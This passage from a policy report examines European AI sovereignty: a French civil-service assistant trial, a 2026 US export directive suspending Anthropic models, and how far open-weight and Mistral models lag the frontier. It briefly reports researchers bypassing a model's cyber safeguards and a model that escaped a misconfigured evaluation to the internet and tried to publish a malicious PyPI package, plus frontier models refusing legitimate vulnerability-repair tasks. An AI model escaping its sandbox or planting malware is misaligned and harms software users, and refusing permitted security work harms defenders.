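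Philippe Latombe, who is also challenging the EU-US data framework in court, chaired the inquiry. After almost 50 hearings, he concluded that the French state had made progress towards sovereign clouds. But he said that "operators of vital importance", the companies and bodies whose failure would endanger the country, still depended heavily on American clouds. He suggested that they may care more about cybersecurity than about sovereignty. That is reasonable for a power company that hackers target every day and that has never lost a supplier to sanctions.

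Comparable figures for AI models do not exist. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024, but it did not ask whose models they used. The American share of AI use could be higher than 80%, because American developers make the best-known chatbots, or it could be lower, because many firms run open-weight models that do not appear in spending figures.

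The French administration plans a single national assistant, but AI work still varies between ministries. DINUM has counted more than 140 AI products in central government, and the number of projects per ministry ranges from 0 to 74, according to *Le déploiement de l'intelligence artificielle dans les administrations publiques* (Letier, Mercier and colleagues, 2026), a report by three government inspectorates. Several ministries were developing their own general-purpose assistants. From 2023 to 2025, DINUM, the ministries and the national employment agency committed a total of €53.6 million to AI, which the inspectors considered little compared with large companies' spending.

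In June 2026 the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced a further €655 million for AI, to fund research, computing capacity, support for business and a single sovereign assistant for about a million state employees. He did not name a supplier (The Next Web, *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot*, 2026). Mistral is the obvious candidate, since a witness at another hearing of the Assemblée nationale described the state's shared AI platform as a partnership with Outscale and Mistral.

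The assistant's sovereignty is debatable. In a written question recorded by the Assemblée nationale, a member of parliament complained that the government had not disclosed where it would host the tool, and that Mistral's main investors were not European. The complaint about investors is only partly fair, because the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML became Mistral's largest shareholder in September 2025, and minority investors do not necessarily control a company.

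### When the approved tool is not the preferred one

The French civil-service trial is the best evidence of what happens when an employer gives a sovereign model to staff who know American ones. DINUM gave out 10,000 licences. Researchers and the state's public-service reform agency, DITP, then surveyed users in the economy and justice ministries. DITP's *Expérimentation de l’Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026) reports the results.

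Three quarters of testers found the assistant useful for their job, and 65% would recommend it to a colleague, but 57% thought other generative AI tools met their needs better. One said ChatGPT was better because its answers were fuller and better structured, while the assistant's were sometimes rather short. Only 20% of testers were beginners, so most had some basis for comparison. Their complaints could stem from the assistant's features as much as from the Mistral model behind it.

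The policy still changed what people did. In the survey, 56% of users said they now used non-sovereign tools such as ChatGPT less often at work. If the same people answered both questions, at least 13% had cut their use of non-sovereign tools even though they thought other tools were better. The remaining 44% may include people who answered neutrally or never used such tools at work, as well as those who used them as much as before.

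DITP also measured the assistant's effect on two tasks, using 33 volunteers and independent markers.

| Task | Time without AI | Time with the assistant | Mark out of 20 without AI | Mark with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replying to a chain of emails | 21 minutes | 19 minutes | 14.14 | 15.09 |
| Summarising a six-page document | 33 minutes | 28 minutes | 14.15 | 15.43 |

The gains are modest, and DITP warns against applying them to the whole civil service. The experiment also compared the assistant only with unaided work. This was a missed opportunity, because the state was going to use the results to decide what to buy. A third group using a frontier model would have shown how much quality, if any, the state gave up by choosing a sovereign tool.

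Use was fairly light. The 10,000 users sent a little over half a million messages in six months, according to DINUM's *L'Assistant*. That is about two messages per user per week.

Officials who dislike the approved tool, or have none, can open an unapproved one in their browser. Letier and colleagues estimate that up to 40% of French public employees use AI without their employer's approval. The figure comes from a survey of local authorities, so it is weak evidence about ministries. A second survey, DITP's *Perception des agents publics sur l'arrivée de l'IA au travail* (2026), covered 1,867 public employees who already had some contact with AI tools. It found that 85% used tools from their employer and 55% used chatbots informally, on their own initiative, so at least 40% must have used both.

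Giving people an approved tool does not stop them using others, but it is less certain that they do so because the approved tool is weaker. When DITP asked about the main obstacles to wider use of AI, the most common answer was the performance and quality of the tools provided (47%), followed by lack of training (44%). Only 31% had received training from their employer. DITP did not ask which unapproved chatbots people used, and some could have been using Mistral's own consumer app.

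An official who pastes a case file into a personal ChatGPT account defeats the purpose of a sovereign service. The ministry also has no log of the exchange, so it cannot check the answer or investigate a leak. A sovereignty rule that makes the approved tool less attractive could therefore reduce the state's control over its data, at least where staff ignore the rule.

*ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the French government was forbidding civil servants to use tools such as ChatGPT as it extended its own tool to all staff. DINUM's *Guide d'usage de l'IA pour les agents publics de l'État* (2026), published the same month, has no regulatory force, so a binding ban would have to rest on other rules. The inspectors had recommended giving every public employee access to a secure general-purpose tool. The trial offers some support for that, since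 over half of the surveyed users turned to foreign tools less often. But 86% of respondents were in the most senior grades of the civil service, and the rest of the workforce may respond differently.

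## Access cut off or delayed by the US government and by developers

A ministry that moves its staff to a sovereign chatbot narrows their options, but it can reverse that decision. Europeans can also lose access to a model, or wait months for it, because of decisions by the US government or US developers. The US government caused the most abrupt interruption so far in June 2026, and European sovereignty policy played no part in it.

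### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before sending either model abroad or releasing it to any foreign national, even one of its own employees in the United States. Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

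The directive came after Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's later tests, several weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the directive deprived European companies of a model because of an ability that foreign spies could get from other models. The US government may have worried more about what the next bypass would expose. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a method that defeats such safeguards broadly.

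Anthropic was also in conflict with the Trump administration. It had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. It is unclear whether this dispute influenced the directive, but European customers of American developers have to consider that such disputes could affect their access.

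### Who lost access, and for how long

News reports differ on whether the cut-off applied to foreigners or to everyone. The directive covered exports from the United States and releases to foreign persons. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that US export rules define foreign persons as people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, and organisations incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

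European users lost access to Fable 5 because of the directive, and would have lost it even if Anthropic had been able to verify every user's nationality. American users lost access too because Anthropic could not tell them from foreigners.

| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | General public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
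| 26 to 30 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions |
| From 1 July | General public | Approved US institutions, with wider access under discussion |

Lutnick authorised the US institutions in a second letter on 26 June and listed them in an annex. They included large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic described them as organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) noted at the time that it was unclear which companies were on the list. The institutions' foreign employees could also use the model, as could Anthropic's.

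Everyone not on the list remained barred, and Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). An American electricity company could therefore use Mythos 5 to look for flaws in its systems, while a Spanish one with the same equipment could not.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day after a 19-day absence. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the bypass in over 99% of cases. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company also agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity to the US government, and cooperate with it on protocols for future models. Lutnick can reimpose the restrictions if the company breaks its commitments or circumstances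 change.

Anthropic also promised designated US government partners expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that the partners could test these models before a broad release. European users may benefit from that testing, but European authorities received no equivalent promise.

### Is access to a model an export?

Lutnick relied on two provisions of export law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's export regulations let it demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The directive applied to every foreigner in the world, whatever their country or purpose, and the law firm Mayer Brown could find no precedent for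 using these grounds so broadly (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

It is also doubtful that someone in Denmark who sends a prompt and gets an answer has received an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department lacks that power now.

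The Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat prompts and answers as a release of the model, because the user never sees the weights. The department could respond that users can still transfer some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

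Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked for those facts on 18 June in a letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability and whether the Commerce Department had skipped a required public notice process. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never rule on the case.

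Most of the doubt about whether US export law applies concerns remote access. A developer that sends its weights to a sovereign cloud server in Frankfurt is much more clearly exporting technology. European hosting therefore protects customers from a sudden cut-off better than remote access does, but US export law can also block it more easily. The US currently has no general control on weights, because the Trump administration dropped the Biden-era rule that would have created one, but the government could restrict a particular model just by sending another letter.

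### GPT-5.6 and the informal version

On 26 June, the day Lutnick authorised Anthropic's US partners, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only to "a small group of trusted partners" whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI did not receive a directive like Anthropic's, but in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) it said the US government had requested the limited release, and it objected to such a process becoming the long-term default.

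OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the Trump administration would approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. The administration reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before hostile governments could use the models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, ran further tests.

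On 7 July OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July and began expanding the preview worldwide, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. Europeans outside the initial group therefore waited up to 13 days.

According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official denied that OpenAI had needed permission. The official said decisions on timing "rest entirely with the companies" and pointed to an executive order of 2 June that rules out mandatory licensing of AI models. OpenAI formally needed no permission, but it had good reason to comply with a request because the government had just forced its main competitor to withdraw two models. For a European buyer, the effect was the same as a short export ban, and no choice of host would have avoided it.

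### Mythos and ENISA

Developers also limit access for their own reasons. When Anthropic presented its first Mythos model in April 2026, it considered the model too dangerous for the public, and has since limited the Mythos line to selected organisations. The argument for such a staged release is that a model that is very good at finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so defenders should get it first and can then repair their systems before attackers have anything comparable.

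Anthropic has published some evidence that the caution is warranted. A misconfigured evaluation let Mythos 5 reach the open internet, where it tried to put a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of software, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

Defenders whom Anthropic does not select are at a disadvantage. European hospitals and power companies run much of the same software as American ones, so they benefit when somebody repairs a shared flaw. But only the selected organisations can use Mythos to search their own systems for flaws. Anthropic may not be entirely free to choose these organisations. Semafor reported that US officials were concerned about Mythos partners they considered too close to China, apparently including a South Korean telecoms company.

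ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Mythos 5 about three months after the first partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). The European Commission confirmed the access on 10 September. Anthropic had promised it three months earlier, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

The US export controls explain only part of the wait. They lasted 18 days, and the Commission's announcement came 72 days after they ended. The directive did not prevent Anthropic from giving ENISA the model during those 72 days, but when the controls ended, the company was still coordinating with the US government on access for its international partners. It is therefore unclear how much of the remaining delay was due to Anthropic's own decision, to the US government, or to ordinary negotiation over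 security and terms.

It is also unclear what ENISA may do with the model beyond testing it. The stated purpose is to evaluate its cyber capabilities, including its skill at finding vulnerabilities, and its security defences, according to The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026). In the statement quoted in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier did not say whether ENISA may scan the networks of EU institutions, share its findings with national authorities or publish them. European governments could learn from the tests what to expect from attackers with a similar model, but the tests would not give a European hospital access to the model to examine its own systems.

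ENISA's access seems to rest on a voluntary arrangement, since Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic". BDM presents the access as an application of Article 55 of the AI Act, which is doubtful because that article sets duties for the developers of the most capable models and does not entitle ENISA to a copy. ENISA also lacked the latest version, Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released on 1 September and reserved for verified organisations.

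OpenAI was quicker than Anthropic to provide access. ENISA already had GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released only a week before the Commission's announcement. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because GPT-6 Astra was on general sale and Mythos 5 was not.

A foreign government body can get access to a model much earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Britain had no ownership rule compelling Anthropic to cooperate, but the institute had experience testing frontier models. British users still lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June, along with everyone else.

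### Launches that developers delayed in Europe

Other delays have been specific to Europe. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and extended it in May to more than 180 countries and territories, none of them in the EU. It postponed a planned EU launch in June after Ireland's Data Protection Commission objected that it had not received an adequate assessment of the privacy risks. Google launched Bard in the EU on 13 July, after giving users more information about how it used their conversations and more control over that use. Bard's successor, Gemini, is available in the EU.

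Meta excluded Europeans from some of its open-weight models. In July 2024 it announced that it would not release its next image-processing models in the EU, because it found European regulation unpredictable. Its main concern was reportedly whether the GDPR allowed it to train on Europeans' data. When it published Llama 3.2 that September, its terms barred EU residents and EU-based companies from using the versions that read images, although they could use products that others had built with them. The text-only versions were still available. Meta repeated the exclusion for Llama 4 in April 2025.

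This shows a limit to the independence open weights provide. A European developer could easily have obtained a copy of Llama 4, and Meta could not have switched it off. But a hospital's lawyers would be unlikely to approve a service built on a model the hospital had no right to use.

The exclusion matters less than it did, because Europeans have other open-weight models to choose from. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) of the University of Surrey observe that Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead in open-weight models.

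European regulation contributed to both the Google and the Meta decisions, but sovereignty policy did not. The problem was how the companies could use Europeans' data, and European servers or shareholders would not have solved it. Google's delay also improved oversight, because European users got a chatbot with better privacy controls, two months after most of the world. Meta's decision to withhold models from Europe is harder to defend on those grounds, because the models did not become safer in the meantime.

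### How Europeans reacted

Some European lawmakers called the US government's ability to shut off access a "kill switch" and took it as proof that the EU needed AI sovereignty. Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated by their new dependence on American decisions. The European Commission was more restrained and warned that the US controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

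At the end of June, Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). The proposal addresses the right problem because it covers the developer as well as the cloud. A European data centre alone would not have helped in June, since Lutnick addressed his letter to an American company. But moving the company would raise another problem, because taking its weights out of the United States would be an export.

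### Would sovereignty rules have helped?

In Europe, supporters of sovereignty policy concluded from the episode that dependence on American models is dangerous and that Europe therefore needs rules to reduce it. Sceptics replied that no rule about who owns a cloud would have kept the model available, because its developer and the developer's government controlled access.

The supporters are right that dependency is dangerous. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the directive showed this previously theoretical risk to be real, and that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. Mayer Brown warns that any company selling AI-driven cloud services could face similar treatment if the Commerce Department really believes it can regulate remote access.

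The damage was probably modest, however. Fable 5 was three days old when it became unavailable, so few organisations can have come to depend on it. Users could go back to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 or use OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A directive covering every American model would be far more serious, but it would cost American companies much of their foreign revenue, which gives the US government a reason to avoid it.

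It is less clear that sovereignty rules would have left Europeans better off in June. Doctors at a hospital using a Mistral model on a European-owned cloud would have noticed no change on 12 June, but they would not have had Fable 5 the day before either. The hospital accepts a different and possibly weaker model all year so that the US government cannot interrupt its service. That makes sense for an emergency department that would struggle to work without the model, but less so for a press office that could write its own summaries for three weeks.

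A hospital could get this protection by using the strongest American model and keeping a sovereign one as a backup, provided that staff regularly check that the backup works. A purchasing rule that required only such a backup would reduce quality less than one that excluded the American service, but the hospital would have to pay for both models and would still expose its data to the American provider.

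The sceptics are right about Fable 5 as Europeans used it. Nearly all European users reached it through Anthropic or an American cloud company. If an ownership rule had sent them to a European cloud, that cloud would still have needed the weights from Anthropic and a US licence to receive them.

They overstate their case if a European host already has the weights and can keep running the model. The US government could send the host a letter too, since US export rules also cover transfers between foreign countries and within a single foreign country. The host would then have to cut off its customers or risk American penalties. Its choice could well depend on who owns it. Amazon's German subsidiary could hardly defy an order that its parent had to obey, whereas a French company with no American business could more easily consider defying one, at least until it needed new American chips.

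This protection would probably not have been available for Fable 5. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could detect and study attempts to bypass the safeguards, and an isolated European copy would have made this monitoring difficult. Both Anthropic and the US government would therefore have had a safety reason to refuse such a copy, besides any commercial or political one. Older and less dangerous models are better candidates because developers risk less by handing them over.

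Supporters can also argue that, in the long run, guaranteed public customers might help a European developer grow until it can compete at the frontier. Lutnick could not have sent such a developer a letter like the one Anthropic received. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that many countries could follow this path. The cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. Woodward and Rogoyski think smaller countries can achieve control over inference, deployment and data, but cannot train models at the leaders' pace.

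The EU is richer than the countries they mainly have in mind, and it could pool its members' resources. But it would still have to spend heavily for years before a European model could replace one that the US government had withdrawn, and a purchasing rule for hospitals and ministries would fund only a small part of that spending.

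## How far the available alternatives lag in capability

European buyers can download open weights or buy from a European developer if they want a model that no foreign government can easily withdraw. Both options lag behind the best American models in capability, and analysts usually measure the gap in months.

### How to calculate a lag

The usual way to measure an alternative's lag is to take its score on a set of tests and find when a closed model first reached that score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points, a level Fable 5 had reached 177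 days earlier.

A model's lag behind the frontier grows by one day for each day it stays in use. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. For a hospital that keeps a model for two years, the lag at release therefore matters less than how soon its host will install the next model.

Closed models also improve in jumps, so a few points' difference in score can change a lag by weeks. If Kimi had scored slightly higher than Fable 5.1, Raschka would have measured its lag from the release of the next stronger closed model. The method counts only public releases, and laboratories may have had equally strong models in private earlier. Ergo's six-month figure, however, includes the 19 days in June when no customer could use Fable 5.

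Other analysts get different lags from different tests. The research group Epoch AI has an index of general capability, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cybersecurity version of it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cybersecurity tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks, eight of which are private, so outsiders cannot see the questions.

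| Source | What the tests cover | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | The best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
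| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, public benchmarks | The best available | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, private benchmarks | The best available | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows suggest that public benchmarks overstate the capability of open-weight models. Developers can train on public questions or very similar ones, deliberately or by accident. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its Intelligence Index in October to base 60% of it on private tests or hidden answers, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Some of that growth probably came from harder questions, since good models score similarly on easy ones.

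Benchmarks seem to rank models more reliably than they measure the gaps between them. When Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, removed benchmarks that might have leaked into training data, the order of the models hardly changed, but the estimated speed at which AI was getting cheaper changed a great deal. A lag in months depends on the size of the gaps, so "three months" is best read as "a few months".

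### Where Mistral stands

Most of the lags in the table are for Chinese models, but Mistral matters more here because French public bodies have built their assistants on its models.

Mistral trained its largest model, Large 4, in its own European data centres. It released a preview on 6 October 2026 and the weights on 29 October. According to *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026), the company is pitching it to businesses that fear losing access to closed AI. Large 4 scores 26 on the revised Intelligence Index (Raschka, 2026). The next table compares that score with those of other models a European buyer could use, depending on how strict its requirements are.

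| Buyer's requirement | Best model, late October 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
| Processing in Europe | GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI | 57 |
| Open weights from any country | GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 |
| Open weights from any country, after 4 November | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 |
| European developer | Mistral Large 4 | 26 |

By this measure, buyers who required data residency gave up almost no capability, as long as they could buy from OpenAI. Even those tied to AWS and limited to the older Opus 5 lost little. Artificial Analysis gave Opus 5 a score of 51 on the September version of the index, compared with 53 for the leaders. Buyers who insisted on a European developer gave up far more. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that the Large 4 preview scored 38 on the old index.

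That score still made Large 4 the best model from outside the United States and China, so every other European model that Artificial Analysis had tested was weaker. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Small 4 (Reasoning)*, for instance, lists Mistral's smaller model at 11 on an earlier version of the index, compared with a median of 8 for comparable models.

Raschka does not calculate a lag for Large 4, but it is almost certainly longer than Kimi's three months, because Kimi scores 20 points higher. The gap between the best downloadable model and the leader also depends heavily on single releases. It was 26 points on 27 October and fell to 12 eight days later, when Moonshot published Kimi's weights.

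Mistral's own figures are more favourable. In a blind test that Mistral ran with the data company Surge AI, professional annotators rated the quality of code from five models on a scale of 1 to 5. The Large 4 preview scored 3.74, slightly above GLM-5.3 (3.60) and Kimi K3 (3.59) but below Claude Opus 5 (4.22). Human raters may notice qualities that automatic tests miss, but Mistral chose the competitors, and all of them were older than Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5.

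Large 4 is also still improving. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports that three more weeks of training between the preview and the release raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, from 28% to 41%. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on that test, higher than any closed model Artificial Analysis had measured.

A lower price could make up for a weaker model, but it is unclear whether Large 4 is much cheaper than its competitors. Mistral charges a low $0.70 per million input tokens, but LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) called the cost of running the model its biggest weakness at launch. The later training reduced the number of tokens the model needs. Some American models are cheap too. GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI also runs in Europe, scored 55 on the revised index at $1.27 per task, about an eighth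 of what Claude Opus 5.5 cost at its highest setting.

### From months to hours of work

A manager can learn little about what a model can do from its lag in months. The evaluator METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months and that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

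If a model's lag on a general index carried over fully to time horizons, its horizon would be shorter by a factor of 2^(lag ÷ 3.6), with the lag in months.

- A lag of three months gives 2^0.83, or about 1.8, so the 27 hours become about 15.
- A lag of six months gives 2^1.67, or about 3.2, so they become about 8.5.
- A lag of nine months, as on the private benchmarks, gives 2^2.5, or about 5.7, so they become less than 5.

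A lag of a few months can therefore mean that a model can be trusted with only an afternoon's work instead of two days', at least on the kind of task METR uses. This conversion from months of lag to task length may not hold for a particular model, for several reasons.

METR mostly tests software tasks, whereas the general indices also cover knowledge questions and office work. A single figure for the lag averages over differences between tests, and the same model can be ahead on one and far behind on another. Kimi K3.1 Pro led on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but on Terminal-Bench-Science, where the model has to carry out scientific research, it scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

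The doubling rate is a trend across many models, and a particular developer may have put more or less effort into long tasks than its overall score suggests. A 50% success rate is also much too low for most offices. A ministry that needs 99% will get it only on tasks far shorter than the 50% time horizon, and the ratio between two models' time horizons could be different at 99% than at 50%.

Many public-sector tasks are short. Volunteers in the French civil-service trial took about half an hour to summarise a document without AI. That is far shorter than the 8.5-hour horizon of some models, although a long horizon does not guarantee a good summary.

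### Which kinds of work suffer

The gap varies across the kinds of work that the Intelligence Index tests. Raschka breaks down Large 4's result by category. For comparison, the middle column of the next table combines the best result that any model achieved on each test in late October, using the same weights. No single model did that well on every test, so the column somewhat overstates the competition.

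| Category | Best results combined | Mistral Large 4 | Large 4 as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work, such as automating office workflows | 62 | 41 | 66% |
| Coding | 54 | 19 | 35% |
| Science | 67 | 13 | 20% |

Large 4 trails the best models by much less in office work than in science. A research institute that had to use it for experiments and data analysis would lose a lot of capability. Artificial Analysis found the same pattern among open-weight models generally. On Terminal-Bench-Science, the best open-weight model scored 13% in October, and most scored under 10%.

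The capability gap also matters less where even the best model is not good enough. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, to see if they could automate the organisation. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the answer was "not yet". An employer that has to check and redo the work with either model gains less from the stronger one, though it may have less to redo.

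For summaries and routine casework, a model only has to be good enough for the job. A hospital loses little if its model does badly at science but summarises discharge letters reliably. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), published in AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, predicts that open models will spread in this kind of repetitive work.

The French trial only partly supports this view. The Mistral assistant saved staff time, but most testers thought other tools met their needs better. However, the testers may have been using an older and weaker model than Large 4.

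Work in European languages is harder to assess. The Intelligence Index is mainly in English, and Artificial Analysis reports multilingual ability in a separate Multilingual Index, which uses Global-MMLU-Lite, a set of exam questions in many languages. A model could answer those questions well and still write clumsy official letters in Estonian. Mistral says it trained Large 4 on more than 160 languages, including every official language of the EU, which makes good performance more plausible but does not demonstrate it. American models also handle many European languages well. A public body can settle the question more easily than most organisations, because it already has thousands of its own letters and staff who can judge the answers.

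### Software flaws and models that refuse

Finding software flaws is one of the uses where a lag should matter most, because it rewards long, patient work and attackers look for the same flaws. The measured lags of four to seven months are long in a field that moves this fast, though shorter than the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025.

Mistral's Large 4 had the top score, 82%, on a test that involves reproducing a real vulnerability in open-source software and then repairing it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused the task. As Maier notes, the result partly measures refusal policy rather than skill. GPT-6 Astra could probably do very well if it did not refuse.

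But a hospital's security team cannot use an ability that the model's restrictions block. If the team has no special access to a less restricted American model, Large 4 may well be the more capable tool for this job. Most European organisations lack that access, as the slow rollout of Mythos 5 showed. Mistral therefore has a good argument that defenders need a model that will do legitimate vulnerability work, although such a model also helps attackers.

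The lag also limits how long a developer can protect the public by restricting access to a model. ENISA waited until September for access to Mythos 5. Anyone has been able to download Kimi K3.1 Pro since November, and it performs about as well as Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

### Does waiting solve the problem?

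Supporters of sovereign models can argue that the gap is temporary for any given task. Open models usually match a closed model's new ability within a year, and soon afterwards a small model can do the same task on the buyer's own machines. A ministry that finds today's frontier models good enough for its letters would then only have to wait for an open model that writes them as well.

Recent history strongly supports this argument. Willison (2026) reported that in August 2026 Qwen 3.8 27B, a Chinese model with 27 billion parameters, scored the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, released that summer, on the index then in use. Stored at one byte per parameter, Qwen takes up about 27 gigabytes, which fits on a single good GPU. Large 4, with about a trillion parameters, takes up more than a terabyte. A municipality could realistically run Qwen in its own basement but would probably rent machines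 for Large 4.

The savings are less certain than the falling prices suggest. Zhu found that the price of AI of a given quality roughly halves every year. But what buyers paid per completed task stopped falling, because newer reasoning models use many more tokens. A ministry gets the full saving only if it doesn't switch to a model that uses more tokens per task.

The ministry's needs could also change. Interconnects observes that the cost of a task falls dramatically once an open model can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. An office satisfied with summaries in 2025 may by 2027 want an agent that handles a whole case, and its sovereign model would again be some months behind.

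The argument fails more clearly when someone else determines how good the model must be. A security team needs to find flaws before attackers do, so a model that was good enough in June may be inadequate in December if attackers have moved to a better one. Attackers don't need the newest model, and they can use the same cheap, local models that help a ministry with its letters. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) showed in a controlled test that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update.

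Routine casework can become adversarial too. An older model may be adequate for reading benefits applications until fraudsters start using a newer one to forge the supporting documents. The benefits office would then need a better model to detect forgeries, even if the old one still summarized applications well.

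## How well the alternatives have been tested for safety

A buyer cannot tell from a capability score whether anyone has checked a model for dangerous abilities, weak safeguards or a tendency to ignore its instructions. European law requires such checks only for the largest models, and developers do not have to publish most of the results.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, normally the company that develops it and offers it in the EU. Gomes (2026) sets out the thresholds in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The European Commission generally treats a model that can produce text, images or video as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations. Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The provider can contest that presumption, and the Commission can also designate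 a model below that threshold as posing a systemic risk.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary open-source model | Systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
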